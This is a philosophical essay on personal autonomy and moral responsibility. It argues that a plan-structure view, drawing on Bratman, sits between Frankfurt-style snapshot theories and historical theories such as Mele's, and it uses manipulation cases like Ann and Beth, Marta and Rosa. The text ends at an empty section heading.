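# Plans over time and personal autonomy: between present-state and historical theories

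## What theories of personal autonomy disagree about

A person has personal autonomy, or self-governance, when she directs her own thought and action, so that what she does counts as her own. Someone who claims the right to run part of her own life demands much the same thing as people in a region who want to make their own rules and reject the authority of outsiders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) explains that the individual case has a difficulty the political one lacks. When an army dictates to a president which laws to approve, anyone can see who gives the orders, but in a single person the governor and the governed are the same. Yet people do act from cravings and compulsions that seem to push them around from outside. They also act under the influence of parents, friends and circumstances without losing control of their lives. A theory of autonomy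 has to distinguish these two kinds of influence. Philosophers agree that the standard examples, such as brainwashing and addiction, threaten autonomy, but they disagree about why.

Most theories set requirements of two kinds, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) labels competency and authenticity. Competency covers abilities such as rational thought and self-control. Authenticity requires that the desires and values on which a person acts are in some sense her own, and present-state and historical theories disagree mostly about what makes them so. Theories must also specify how demanding their requirements are. Basic autonomy is a status that most adults have and that protects them from paternalistic interference, while ideal autonomy is a goal that perhaps nobody reaches. The term can apply to a whole person or to a single trait.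 For example, a smoker who cannot stop may be autonomous in general but not with regard to cigarettes. On why autonomy matters, Enoch (2022), in *Autonomy as Non‐alienation, Autonomy as Sovereignty, and Politics*, starts from the assumption, shared by many others, that a life is better, other things being equal, if the values and choices of the person living it largely shape it.

### Freedom, morality and responsibility

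Freedom of action is the ability to do what one wants, while autonomy concerns whether those wants are one's own. A prisoner may hold firmly to values that are entirely her own but have almost no freedom to act on them. An addict who can easily buy drugs is free to do what she wants, but she may still feel controlled by her craving.

Moral autonomy, in Immanuel Kant's sense, is narrower and stricter than personal autonomy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* describes it as the capacity to give oneself the moral law by acting on principles that any rational being could will. Kant counted decisions made from feeling or inclination as heteronomous, or directed by something other than the person's own rational will. Most theories of personal autonomy do not require this kind of moral self-legislation or exclude such motives. A person can govern herself in choosing a career or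 a hobby out of affection or ambition. On most accounts, she can also govern herself in doing something immoral, such as robbing a bank.

Moral responsibility is harder to distinguish from autonomy. Roughly, a person is morally responsible for an action when it makes her a fitting target for moral judgment, or for attitudes such as gratitude and resentment. John Martin Fischer, in a chapter of O'Connor and Sandis's *A Companion to the Philosophy of Action* (2010), argues that autonomy requires responsibility and something more, which he describes, in an admitted metaphor, as listening to one's own voice. For example, someone who goes out drinking from weakness of will, though she thinks she ought to stay at home, can be fully responsible for going, but it is much less clear whether she is governing herself.

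The relation between autonomy and responsibility may not be as simple as Fischer suggests. The entry *Personal Autonomy* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that a person who cannot tell right from wrong could still govern herself, and so could do wrong autonomously without being to blame. Fischer separates being responsible from being blameworthy. This reduces the conflict but probably does not remove it, since it is doubtful that resentment of any kind is appropriate toward a person who cannot grasp moral reasons at all.

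These distinctions matter because some philosophers have moved between the two subjects. Fischer describes "parallel literatures" on responsibility and autonomy, with similar analyses and objections but surprisingly little contact. Both literatures start from the theory of the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who was originally trying to explain the freedom that responsibility requires. Gerald Dworkin proposed a very similar theory as an account of autonomy. Fischer complains that Frankfurt and others gradually slid from one topic to the other, which he calls "mission creep".

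Thought experiments about responsibility can still inform a discussion of autonomy, provided we are careful about what we infer from them. If autonomy requires responsibility, then any manipulation that destroys a person's responsibility also destroys her autonomy. But showing that a manipulated person remains responsible does not show that she governs herself. Whether a blameless person lacks autonomy depends on why she is blameless. She lacks it if the reason is that her motives were not really hers, but if she simply could not have known that she was doing harm, the action may be fully her own.

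### Frankfurt's hierarchy

Frankfurt's essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" appeared in 1971, and Watson (1982) reprinted it in *Free Will* alongside his own rival theory. Frankfurt begins with first-order desires, which are desires to do or not to do something. People also have second-order desires, which are desires to have or be rid of some first-order desire. A person's will, in his terms, is the desire that actually moves her to act. A second-order volition is a second-order desire that a particular first-order desire be one's will.

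Frankfurt illustrates the need for second-order volitions with a doctor who treats drug addicts. The doctor wants to feel a desire for the drug so that he knows what their craving is like, but he does not want that desire to lead him to take any. So he has a second-order desire but no second-order volition, and he is not trying to change what he will do.

Frankfurt's everyday example is a man who wants to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work. He might also want to go and chat with a colleague. Both desires are his in the sense that he has them. If he gets up and chats, he does something he wants to do, but not from the desire he wanted to move him. His wish to be moved by the desire to work is a second-order volition. By forming it, Frankfurt says, he identifies with that desire, making it more truly his own, and withdraws from the other. When he stays at his desk because he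 wants to work, and wants that desire to prevail, he has the will he wants.

Frankfurt illustrates the theory with three addicts. The unwilling addict craves the drug but also wants to refrain, and he wants to act on the desire to refrain. He takes the drug every time, and he can sensibly complain that the force moving him is not his own. The second addict has the same conflicting desires but does not care which one he acts on. Frankfurt calls him a "wanton", a term he also applies to animals and small children. Wantons may reason cleverly about how to get what they want, but they do not care what those wants are. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would restore the craving if it faded. His will is not free, because he could not change it if he tried. Frankfurt nonetheless holds that he takes the drug freely, because he has made the desire that moves him his own.

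Watson objected that higher-order desires are simply more desires, with no special authority unless the person identifies with them too, which seems to require a third level of desires, then a fourth, and so on. Frankfurt had partly anticipated this objection. He argued that a person who commits himself decisively to a desire leaves no further question open at any higher level. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later explained a decisive commitment as one that a person makes without reservation, seeing no reason to go on deliberating. Frankfurt calls such a person "wholehearted".

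None of these conditions concerns how the person came to have her desires, and this is deliberate. In a later reply to Fischer, which Mele quotes in *Moral Responsibility* (2025), Frankfurt considers someone who does what he wants, is wholeheartedly behind the desire, and has attitudes that fit well enough into the rest of his psychology. Frankfurt writes that, for the man's responsibility, "it really does not matter how he got that way." He accepts that if a manipulator gave somebody an entirely new character, that person would be responsible for the resulting choices. His reason is that circumstances outside our control form all of us, and he sees no difference in principle between natural forces and another person's design.

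He had already imagined, in the 1971 essay, that someone deliberately turned the willing addict into an addict. He suggested that this person and the addict may both be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug. He compared them to two people who, unaware of each other, flick two switches at the same instant, either of which would turn on the light. Each is fully but not solely responsible for the light's going on.

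These remarks are about responsibility, so by the rule just given they don't directly settle anything about autonomy. But causes are also irrelevant in theories of autonomy modeled on Frankfurt's. Cyr calls Frankfurt's account "structuralist" because only the structure of a person's psychology at the time of action matters to it. *Personal Autonomy*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses the wider label "coherentist" for theories on which people govern themselves when their motives agree with whatever attitude represents their point of view. On a strict theory of this sort, the origin of that attitude makes no difference.

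The standard worry about such theories is manipulation. In the introduction to his collection, Watson asks whether the citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whom the state conditions from birth to like their assigned lives, might have perfectly effective second-order volitions. They suffer no inner conflict and act on the desires they want to act on. If their autonomy is impaired, the problem lies in how they acquired their second-order attitudes, which a theory designed for addiction and compulsion does not address. Watson adds in a footnote that the point applies equally to his own theory, which replaces second-order desires with judgments about what is valuable.

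### Two kinds of historical condition

Historical theories answer that worry by making a person's past part of what makes her autonomous. Alfred Mele has defended such a view since the 1990s, which he calls externalism and states for moral responsibility. On his view, people are sometimes responsible for an action partly because of how they came to be in the inner condition that produced it. If they had reached exactly the same condition in a different way and done the same thing, they would not have been responsible. Historical theorists disagree about whether autonomy requires having a certain kind of past or lacking a certain kind.

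Fischer and Mark Ravizza take the positive side in their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*. They hold that a person is responsible for an action only if the psychological mechanism behind it is her own, and that she makes it her own by "taking responsibility" for it. As Mele describes the account, she does this by coming to see herself as an agent whose choices have effects in the world and as a fair target for attitudes such as resentment and gratitude. She must also have based these beliefs, in an appropriate way, on her evidence. A child who breaks a friend's toy, sees the friend cry and hears the reproach is on the way to forming such beliefs from such evidence. This last requirement makes the theory historical, if it means that the beliefs must come partly from the results of one's own past actions.

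Mele requires only the absence of a certain kind of past. The past he has in mind is one in which somebody installed a person's values by means that bypassed her capacity to assess them and to accept or reject them for herself. He is careful not to claim too much, and his most exact formulation covers only severe cases. A person does not act freely, and is not morally responsible for an action, when all of the following hold:

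- For years, until the manipulators got hold of him, his values kept him from even wanting to do such a thing.
- He was morally responsible for having those long-standing values.
- Shortly before the action, manipulators abruptly overturned those values, so that the action came to attract him. He had not agreed to this and bore no responsibility for it.
- As a result he either cannot bring himself to do otherwise, or could do so only by drawing on other values that the manipulators implanted, radically unlike the ones they erased.

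A person is responsible for an action, then, only if she does not fit this description. This condition does not require her to have a past.

Mele stops there because of cases like Athena, who comes into existence by magic as a complete adult, with beliefs, desires and values in place and the power to shed any of them. Mele argued in 1995 that, other things being equal, nothing prevents Athena from holding her values autonomously. She has never done anything, so if she can be responsible for her first action, every positive requirement is false. Athena may not be possible, since on Donald Davidson's theory of thought, a being who came about in that way would have no thoughts at all. Mele does not try to settle this, and remains agnostic about a related case, in which technicians give a cloned body the psychology of a normal adult and the resulting being lives for one minute.

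He also has a more ordinary example, aimed at Fischer and Ravizza. Phil, a kind man, has long believed on philosophical grounds that nobody deserves praise or blame. One night surgeons implant the opposite belief. The next morning he spends several hours helping to build a house for charity, as he often does on weekends, and for once thinks he deserves some credit. Phil did not get his new view of himself from evidence about his past conduct, yet few readers will want to deny that he is responsible for his good deed. The surgery is as fanciful as anything in the other cases, but the example casts doubt on the idea that responsibility requires having acquired this particular belief in the right way.

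Defenders of a positive condition can still ask why bypassing a person's capacities is bad. Plausibly, it is bad because it takes away her chance to shape her own values. That would explain why it matters even to someone who never used the chance and just adopted her parents' outlook. But Athena has had no such chance either. If this is the reason behind the negative condition, it also supports a positive one, and Athena's first action is not free.

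John Christman's historical theory differs in letting the person judge her own past. In his 1991 version, a person is autonomous with regard to a desire if she did not resist its development while attending to it, or would not have resisted had she attended to it. Her reflection must also be uninhibited, minimally rational and free of self-deception. In *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), Christman conceded that his focus on desires was too narrow and extended the test to values, character traits and other psychological states.

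His 2009 book *The Politics of Persons* replaces resistance with alienation. A woman is autonomous with regard to a trait if she would not feel alienated from it when she reflected, under a variety of conditions, on the trait and how it arose, provided that she is a competent agent and nothing distorts her reflection. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of the book explains that alienation combines judgment and feeling, so she would feel constrained by the trait and want decidedly to repudiate it. A daughter of strict musicians might look back on the hours of forced practice and find that she can accept her love of music as part of her life story. She then meets this test, even if she could not give music up.

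The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the test has trouble with people who endorse a desire but reject the way they got it. The daughter may love music but hate what her parents did. A skilled manipulator could also implant contentment along with the trait. For the proviso about distortion to rule that out, Christman has to say which influences distort reflection without already assuming which influences undermine autonomy.

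### Ann and Beth

Mele's best-known case illustrates the dispute most clearly, and he presents it as a case about autonomy, so it doesn't have to be adapted from the literature on responsibility. Ann and Beth are equally talented philosophers in the same department. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Beth values many things above philosophy. She has thought through her priorities over many years, enjoys the life they give her, and is confident that long days in the office would ruin the richness of that life.

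Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann. When ordinary persuasion fails, he hires psychologists to find out why Ann is so productive, and they trace it to her peculiar hierarchy of values. He then has brainwashers install the same hierarchy in Beth and erase every value that competes with it, all without either woman's knowledge.

Beth wakes up as Ann's psychological twin in the respects that matter. Surprised by the change, she wonders why philosophy now absorbs her and her social life seems dull, and concludes that she must have grown tired of her old way of living without noticing. Her new values hold up when she examines them critically, just as Ann's would, and she embraces her new life wholeheartedly.

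By Frankfurt's standard, Beth is now as autonomous as Ann. But Mele finds it hard not to see Beth as unfree in an important part of her life. The dean violated her autonomy, and since the women's present psychologies match, Mele concludes that the difference must lie in how each acquired her values.

That last step is too quick, because Beth's story differs from Ann's in more than the cause of her values. Ann's working day continues the life she was already leading, while Beth's breaks with years of considered priorities and with whatever she had arranged because of them. A theory could count that break against Beth's autonomy, whatever caused it. Historical theorists don't think that only origins matter, either. *Beyond History* points out that Mele himself holds that full autonomy also depends on how a person goes on holding her attitudes and on how they influence what she does. Beth's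 case therefore leaves room for an answer that neither camp has given, and raises the question of whether a theory of autonomy must choose between the present moment and the causal past.

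## Why a theory that ignores origins need not look only at the present

A theorist of autonomy can ignore everything outside the moment in question, or only how a person first acquired her attitudes. Philosophers often treat these as the same position, which makes it seem that anyone who rejects historical theories has to judge autonomy from a single moment.

On a snapshot theory, which some philosophers call a time-slice theory, a person's autonomy at a moment depends only on facts about that moment. If two people are exactly alike at time t, they are equally autonomous at t, whatever happened before or happens later. A woman is a widow today only because her spouse died earlier, so her being a widow doesn't count as a fact about today in this sense. If facts of that sort counted, we could redescribe any part of the past as a fact about the present, and every theory would be a snapshot theory.

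On an ahistorical theory, what first caused a person's attitudes makes no difference to how autonomous that person is. Suppose two people differ only in that one got her attitudes from a good teacher and the other got the same attitudes from a hypnotist. From then on, the attitudes last, change and lead to action in the same way in both. The theory implies that the two people are equally autonomous throughout.

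Every snapshot theory is ahistorical. Causes come before their effects, so whatever first produced an attitude a person has at t happened before t. If we change only that cause, the person is the same at t, so on a snapshot theory her autonomy at t is the same too.

A theory that ignores origins need not be a snapshot theory, as a crude example shows. Suppose a person acts autonomously only if she has had the intention she is acting on for at least a week. Two people might be exactly alike now, although one formed her plan months ago and the other formed it this morning. On this theory only the first is autonomous, so it is not a snapshot theory. But it doesn't matter where the intention came from. A plan from her mother and a plan from a hypnotist count equally, provided she has had it for a week. Nobody should believe this theory, but it is consistent, which is enough for the argument.

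There are therefore three possible positions:

| | Origins make no difference | Origins make a difference |
|---|---|---|
| **Only the present moment counts** | Snapshot theory | Impossible, because origins lie in the past |
| **Other moments count too** | Plan-structure view | Historical theory |

Suppose Marta spends a Saturday restoring an old boat. On a snapshot theory like Frankfurt's, whether she is autonomous depends only on her state of mind that Saturday, and in particular on whether she wants to be moved by her desire to work on the boat. On a plan-structure view, it also matters whether the day's work is part of a plan she is carrying out. For example, she may have decided last autumn to have the boat ready by summer, and since then bought timber and turned down a holiday. On a historical theory, it also matters how she came to want the boat. If a hypnotist planted the desire,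 she may not be autonomous even if she meets the conditions of the other two theories.

A snapshot theory can still give time a large role. In *Towards a structural ownership condition on moral responsibility*, Matheson (2019) proposes that a psychological state is a person's own when it belongs to, or rests on, a coherent set of such states. To explain coherence, he imagines an ideal narrator who knows everyone's mind. The narrator must be able to tell an intelligible story about why the person acted, how she believes she became someone who does such things, and how the action fits her plans. In Matheson's example, Ben gives money to a homeless person with a dog, partly because he grew up with dogs and likes them.

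The story goes back to Ben's childhood, but the narrator uses only Ben's current psychology, namely the memories and plans he has now. Presumably the narrator could tell much the same story about a duplicate of Ben who came into existence this morning, with apparent memories of dogs he never owned. On a plan-structure view, by contrast, it matters whether Marta really made her decision last autumn, and a false memory of making it would not be enough.

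Matheson's proposal also shows that snapshot theorists have more resources than their critics sometimes suppose. He discusses Larry, whom a stage hypnotist gives just enough new psychology to make him rob a bank. Historical theorists hold that Larry is not responsible because the motives behind the robbery are not his own. Matheson agrees, but thinks a condition on Larry's present psychology can explain why. It is less clear that such a condition would help with Beth's case, since the dean's brainwashers erased all the values that competed with her new ones.

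A theory that covers a longer period can still be a snapshot theory. Someone might hold, for example, that a person governs herself through a week if she passes Frankfurt's test at each moment of it. But on odd days of the month a man might be wholeheartedly set on becoming a doctor, and on even days a carpenter. He may pass the test at every moment, though he will probably never become either. We have to compare one day with another to find anything wrong.

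### How philosophers have run the two ideas together

The supplement on recent theories of responsibility in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* describes internalist theories as those on which the way a person acquired her psychological structure is irrelevant. It then concludes that "Internalist theories are thus current time-slice theories." This doesn't follow, because a theory can ignore how a person's psychological structure originated without looking only at the present.

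The supplement compares the properties that matter on internalist theories to weight and shape, which an object has regardless of how it came to have them. It compares those that matter on historical theories to being a sunburn or a genuine dollar bill. A burn is a sunburn only if the sun caused it, and a dollar bill is genuine only if the government issued it. These comparisons are helpful, but they leave out properties such as the steadiness of a drumbeat. Steadiness differs from weight because a drumbeat is not steady or unsteady at any single instant. It also differs from being a sunburn, since it doesn't matter whether a drummer or a machine produces the beats.

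The omission affects how the supplement classifies the philosopher Michael Bratman, who explains intentions by their place in larger plans that organize a person's activity over time. The supplement attributes "an historical thesis" to him and counts him as an externalist, along with Mele and Fischer, solely because his theory relates a person's present intentions to her past activities and future commitments. But this classification follows only if every theory that takes the past into account is a theory about origins.

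Zimmerman (2002), in *Reasons-responsiveness and ownership-of-agency*, also divides the field in two, describing it as a dispute between structuralists and historicists. Cyr, in *Why History Matters for Moral Responsibility*, contrasts structuralism with historicism, which holds that how a person came to have her psychological structure can make a difference. Neither description fits a theory on which a person's earlier plans matter but their causes do not. Matheson requires a historical condition to refer to the person's past, if she has one, and on that test alone Marta's decision last autumn would count as historical.

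Cyr defends what he calls a middle path, but it is a different one. On his view, a person's history can reduce her responsibility for an action but cannot by itself remove it. Beth is responsible for staying late to review a manuscript, but less so than Ann would be. Her new values are a matter of luck, which reduces her control over actions that spring from them. If she reflects on these values and reshapes them over the years, luck plays a smaller part and her responsibility grows. Cyr thus combines a snapshot theory of whether a person is responsible with a historical theory of how responsible she is. His view gives no special role to plans, or to any other connection across time that is independent of origins.

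A contributor to a 2005 symposium on Fischer and Ravizza's theory, in the journal *Philosophical Explorations*, conceded in a footnote that treating time-slice and ahistorical theories as one might blur a significant distinction. The footnote refers readers to Watson's 2001 review of Fischer and Ravizza's book. The contributor still treated the two as one, seeing no danger to the argument at hand.

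Confusing snapshot theories with ahistorical ones is often harmless. Frankfurt's theory is a snapshot theory and therefore ahistorical, so a critic who only wants to refute Frankfurt can ignore the difference. The difference matters when somebody argues that snapshot theories fail and that a historical theory must therefore be true. Fischer and Ravizza come close to this in their 1998 book, where they motivate a historical account by pointing to the inadequacies of time-slice models. Bratman objected that their manipulation cases count only against a "mere time-slice mesh", a theory on which it is enough for a person's attitudes to agree with one another at a moment.

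In *Replies* (2000), Fischer and Ravizza answer partly with the case of Mary, who has always strongly supported a woman's right to choose abortion. Without her knowledge, a surgeon implants an opposing hierarchy of preferences. This hierarchy would still respond to good reasons on the other side if she came to recognize them. Fischer and Ravizza judge that Mary is not responsible for what she then does, at least until she takes responsibility for the new mechanism. They infer that a person's connection to her reasons must have the right sort of history.

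But Mary's case, like Beth's, combines a strange cause with a break from what she had always stood for. To find out whether the cause matters by itself, we would need to compare two people who started with no view on abortion. One acquires her view from a surgeon and the other from her upbringing, and both live by it for thirty years. We might still say that the surgeon wronged the first woman, but it is much less obvious that, after thirty years, she is not acting on her own conviction.

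### Nozick on justice over time

Robert Nozick, an American political philosopher, distinguished ignoring origins from looking only at the present in his theory of justice, long before this debate. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he argued that whether people are entitled to what they own depends on how they got it. He contrasted this with "current time-slice" principles, on which we judge a distribution only by who has what at a given moment. He noted that a principle could instead apply to a series of moments, for example by giving someone more now to make up for her having had less before. Nozick still considered such a principle unhistorical, and grouped it with time-slice principles as "end-result principles".

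For example, two sisters might take the larger bedroom in alternate years. The arrangement is unequal in any one year but equal over two. We can see this without knowing whether the sisters agreed to it or their parents imposed it. Schmidtz (2012), in *Nozick*, makes a related point about patterned principles, under which people's shares should vary with some feature such as merit or need. He argues that not all patterned principles are time-slice principles, so an objection to time-slice principles does not automatically apply to every patterned principle.

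Nozick thought that extending such principles over time changed nothing important. He objected that they ignore how people acquired their property, and a principle that covers several years can ignore this as easily as one that covers a single day. The parallel therefore shows that a theory can consider several moments without considering origins, but not that such a theory is attractive. Someone convinced that autonomy depends on origins will probably react to a plan-structure view much as Nozick reacted to these principles. Still, origins are not the only reason to be dissatisfied with snapshots, since the man who keeps switching between medicine and carpentry may have acquired both ambitions in an ordinary way.

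### Causes within a chain of plans

A plan-structure view may seem to depend on origins, as a historical theory does, because plans cause later intentions. Suppose Rosa decides on Monday to apply to nursing school, asks a former teacher for a reference on Wednesday, and fills in the form on Friday. On Friday she intends to fill it in because she decided on Monday to apply and has not abandoned that decision. If this connection contributes to her autonomy, then it matters how Friday's intention came about.

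A plan-structure view can consider the causes that connect the members of a chain while ignoring whatever caused the first member. Rosa's decision on Monday is the first member of a chain that runs through Wednesday's request to Friday's form. On this view, it matters how these are connected, but not whether Rosa made the decision because she admired a nurse who looked after her father or because a hypnotist put the idea into her head. This is why the definition of an ahistorical theory mentions only first causes. If an ahistorical theory had to ignore all causes, it could not distinguish someone who carries out a plan from someone who happens to have similar intentions on different days.

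That difference is real. If Rosa forgets the whole project on Thursday night, and a knock on the head on Friday morning happens to give her an intention exactly like the one she lost, she will fill in the form just as she would have otherwise. But she will not be carrying out Monday's decision, because that decision no longer affects what she does.

The same distinction separates two of the best-known manipulation cases, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. They come from Derk Pereboom, who argues that nobody could be responsible for anything if earlier events determined all our actions. In the first case, manipulators electronically stimulate a person's brain to produce each decision from moment to moment, until the person commits a murder. In the second, they program the person long in advance, and the person lives an apparently normal life until the day of the murder.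 Pereboom finds no relevant difference between the cases, but there is one if connections between plans matter. In the first case, earlier decisions do nothing to bring about later ones, so what looks like a plan is only a series of matching intentions. In the second, the manipulators arrange only the beginning, and the person's intentions then lead to one another in the usual way.

The Encyclopedia's supplement raises a version of this as a problem for Bratman, since a programmer could "load in" all the connections over time that his theory requires. This doesn't by itself prove that the theory is ahistorical, because a manipulator might also, as the supplement notes, cause someone to go through the whole process of taking responsibility that Fischer and Ravizza require. But a historical theorist can respond by adding a condition that rules out programming as an acceptable beginning, while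 a defender of the plan-structure view would have to give up the view to do so.

It is not always clear where a chain of plans and policies begins. Rosa's decision may come from a policy of helping people that she adopted as a teenager, and that policy may come from her family's religion. The further back we follow the chain, the more of her upbringing we count as part of it, so critics could object that the middle position is unstable. However far back we go, a historical theorist can still ask whether the chain started in an acceptable way, but on a plan-structure view the answer has no bearing on Rosa's autonomy.

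### Direct and derivative responsibility

Nearly everyone in the debate accepts that history matters in one respect. A drunk driver who runs over a pedestrian may be unable to control the car or understand what he is doing. We blame him anyway, because he chose to drink knowing that he would be driving. Philosophers call this tracing. Timpe explains in *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility* that a person's responsibility for an action can trace back to an earlier time at which he met the conditions for being responsible. The driver is directly responsible for the choice to drink and derivatively responsible for the accident. If somebody had forced the alcohol down his throat and put him behind the wheel, he would have been just as drunk but not to blame.

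Timpe calls giving up tracing altogether "unduly drastic". But if accepting tracing were enough to make a theory historical, almost everyone's theory would be. Fischer and Ravizza did once write that the tracing part of their theory makes it "genuinely historical". Michael McKenna, an American philosopher who has defended ahistorical theories without finally committing himself to one, argues that the dispute should concern only actions for which people are directly responsible. Cyr restricts his definition of structuralism in the same way, because otherwise nobody who accepts tracing could be a structuralist.

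Bratman drew a similar conclusion in his exchange with Fischer and Ravizza. Tracing examples "do no work", he argued, because they show that history can make a person responsible when his present condition would not, but not that a person's present condition is never enough. Fischer and Ravizza conceded that the examples are not decisive, but found it odd that history should matter for people who have lost control of themselves and not for people who still have it. The difference is fairly easy to explain. The drunk driver's present condition cannot make him responsible, so if he is responsible, it must be because of something earlier, whereas a sober driver's present condition may be enough.

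It can be hard to tell which cases are derivative. Timpe discusses an example from Manuel Vargas in which Jeff, a fifteen-year-old, sets out to become a jerk because he thinks it will make him more successful with girls. He succeeds so thoroughly that, as a middle-aged manager, he is needlessly cruel to the employees he has to lay off. Jeff seems responsible for this cruelty, but he could not reasonably have foreseen it at fifteen, so it is difficult to trace his responsibility back to the choice he made then. Vargas thinks many cases have this problem, while Timpe argues that it is less serious once we look more closely at the kind of knowledge that responsibility requires. If Vargas is right and Jeff is still responsible, then his responsibility seems to be direct and to depend on what he is like now, which would help the snapshot theorist.

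The restriction to direct cases also affects what we can learn from Ann and Beth. According to McKenna, Mele takes both women's values to leave them unable to do anything but work. McKenna points out that Ann's freedom is then derivative, because it depends on earlier free choices that made her this way, whereas Beth made no such choices. A defender of Frankfurt can therefore agree that the women differ, just as two equally drunk drivers can differ. McKenna suggests changing the example so that both women hold their values very firmly but could still put an article aside to attend a beloved sister's wedding. The example tests whether someone's present psychology is enough for direct freedom only if it is changed in this way.

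These points carry over to autonomy only in part, since the drunk driver is hardly governing himself as he swerves across the road. Ulysses is a more promising example. He ordered his crew to tie him to the mast so he could hear the Sirens and survive. While they sing, he begs the men to release him, and they refuse because he told them to. He is not directing what happens to him at that moment, but he arguably is over the whole voyage past the Sirens. We could call this derivative self-government, by analogy with the driver. But the driver's choice to drink matters only because it explains the state he is in, whereas Ulysses is bound to the mast as part of a plan that the crew are still carrying out.

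## How plans and policies can speak for a person

Frankfurt held that a kind of desire settles where a person stands when her motives conflict, whereas Bratman holds that a kind of plan does. Bratman set out this theory in essays written between 2000 and 2005 and collected in *Structures of Agency* (2007). Philosophers say that an attitude of the right sort "speaks for" a person, and Bratman also says that it has agential authority. This means that when the attitude guides her action, she herself is guiding the action, which is not just the result of one motive happening to outweigh another.

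Bratman's *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000) starts from three features of adult human beings: we reflect on our motives, we make plans and policies in advance, and we think of ourselves as lasting over time and as beginning, developing and finishing projects. Frankfurt built his theory on reflection alone, whereas Bratman uses the other two features to explain why some reflective attitudes have authority over the rest.

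### What a plan does

Bratman developed his account of plans in the 1980s, in opposition to a view that Donald Davidson had made standard. On that view, a person acts intentionally when a desire, together with a belief about how to satisfy it, causes what she does. Verrucci (2016), in *L'intenzione come autogoverno attraverso il tempo*, illustrates what this leaves out with a driver choosing between two equally good roads. Her desire to arrive and her beliefs about the roads favor neither. Once she intends to take one, she has to watch for its turns and can forget about the other road, although she wants and believes much the same as before.

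Marta's decision to have her boat ready by summer works in this way over several months. It settles a question, so she no longer spends her evenings wondering whether to sell the boat. It leaves open how to do the job, so she has new problems to solve, such as where to find timber. It rules out some solutions and some other projects, including a holiday lasting all of May. It is also stable, so one wet weekend is not enough to make her reconsider it. Bratman's *Rational Planning Agency* (2017) connects these functions with norms of rationality. Under these norms, Marta's plans should be consistent with one another, she should settle on the means they require, and she should not drop them too easily.

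A plan therefore does more than add another consideration to weigh. In his first book, which Verrucci quotes, Bratman calls intentions "framework reasons". They help determine which options are relevant and admissible, while ordinary desires and beliefs supply the reasons for and against those options. When Marta compares two timber merchants, her plan doesn't favor either of them, but without it she would have no reason to compare them.

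People need plans because they have little time to deliberate and often have to act when they cannot think clearly. Cullity and Gerrans (2004), in *Agency and policy*, explain that on Bratman's theory plans serve to extend the influence of today's deliberation into the future and to make coordination possible, both within one life and between people. Marta's brother can arrange to borrow the boat in July because he can rely on her having finished it by then.

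*Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026) disputes part of this picture. It attributes to Bratman the claims that forming an intention ends deliberation and that the person then reasons about means instead of ends. It argues that both claims fit badly with reinforcement learning, an approach in cognitive science on which people make choices, observe the outcomes and compare them with what they expected. Someone who keeps learning in this way always has a reason to reconsider her ends. This seems true of many projects, since Marta may discover only by working on the boat that she hates the work. But Bratman needs only the weaker claim that a plan resists reconsideration. If nothing counted as settled even for a while, Marta could not sensibly order the timber.

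### From plans to policies about reasons

A policy is a general plan for a recurring kind of situation. Gaitán Torres (2009), in *Planes, autonomía y jerarquía*, gives the examples of always wearing a seat belt and never leaving work until after dinner. Policies have the same functions as other plans. A woman whose policy is to see the dentist every year has to keep a day free for it. In Verrucci's version of the example, her son can plan to have friends over while she is out.

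People can also have policies about their own practical reasoning, which Bratman calls self-governing policies. His examples include trying to be less impatient with others and refusing to treat a desire for revenge as a legitimate consideration. The ones most important to his theory concern how much weight to give something when deciding what to do.

Suppose a colleague once took credit for Nadia's work, and a committee now asks her to assess him for promotion. She would love to get even, and a harsh report would do it. If she had no policy on the matter, she would weigh her desire for revenge as a reason to write a harsh report. She might still write a fair one because she cares about fairness or fears that someone will find out.

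Some years ago, however, Nadia lost a close friend because of a feud, and she adopted a policy of giving her desire for revenge no weight. The desire may be as strong as ever, but she does not count it as a reason, even a small one that could break a tie. She can still criticize her colleague's work if it is poor. As with other plans, she also has to work out how to carry out her policy. Anger may distort her judgment of his work, so she might ask someone else to read the report or decline to write it. If she gives in and makes the report harsher than he deserves, she acts against her own intention, which is a kind of inconsistency. She would not be inconsistent in this way if she merely wished to be less vengeful.

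Bratman had proposed a similar idea in *Identification, Decision, and Treating as a Reason* (1996), where a person identifies with a desire when she decides to treat it as giving her a reason and does treat it that way. Such a decision might cover only one occasion, whereas a policy covers all of Nadia's future dealings with people who have wronged her. This generality matters to Bratman's argument about authority.

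It also matters that these policies concern reasons, not just which desires will win. Gaitán Torres explains this with an addict who, worn down by withdrawal, adopts a policy of letting his craving move him whenever it becomes intense. He acts on a policy about his desires, but the stress of withdrawal drives the policy itself, so he hardly governs himself. Bratman reserves "governance" for cases in which a person treats certain considerations as justifying what she does. This helps explain why an addict who gives in to his craving without seeing any reason to does not govern himself, but it helps less if withdrawal has driven him to adopt a policy of counting the craving as a good reason. To disqualify that policy, it seems we would have to look at how he came to have it.

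According to Gaitán Torres, Bratman thinks the policies should be about desires because anger, jealousy, shame and appetite often arise whatever we think of their objects, and we manage such motives better if we decide in advance how to treat them. Nadia could reflect on whether revenge is worth having without thinking about her own psychology, but her desire for it might persist whatever she concluded. Policies about desires give Bratman a hierarchy like Frankfurt's, except that the higher attitudes are intentions.

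Self-governing policies also cover choices that a person's judgments about value leave open. Jean-Paul Sartre described a young man who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. He might think that neither is better. On Bratman's theory, he can still take a stand by adopting a policy of giving his mother's needs more weight, and valuing them more consists in having that policy. Watson's theory, on which a person's standpoint consists of her judgments about what is valuable, has more difficulty with this case because those judgments don't favor either choice.

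### Why a policy counts for more than a desire

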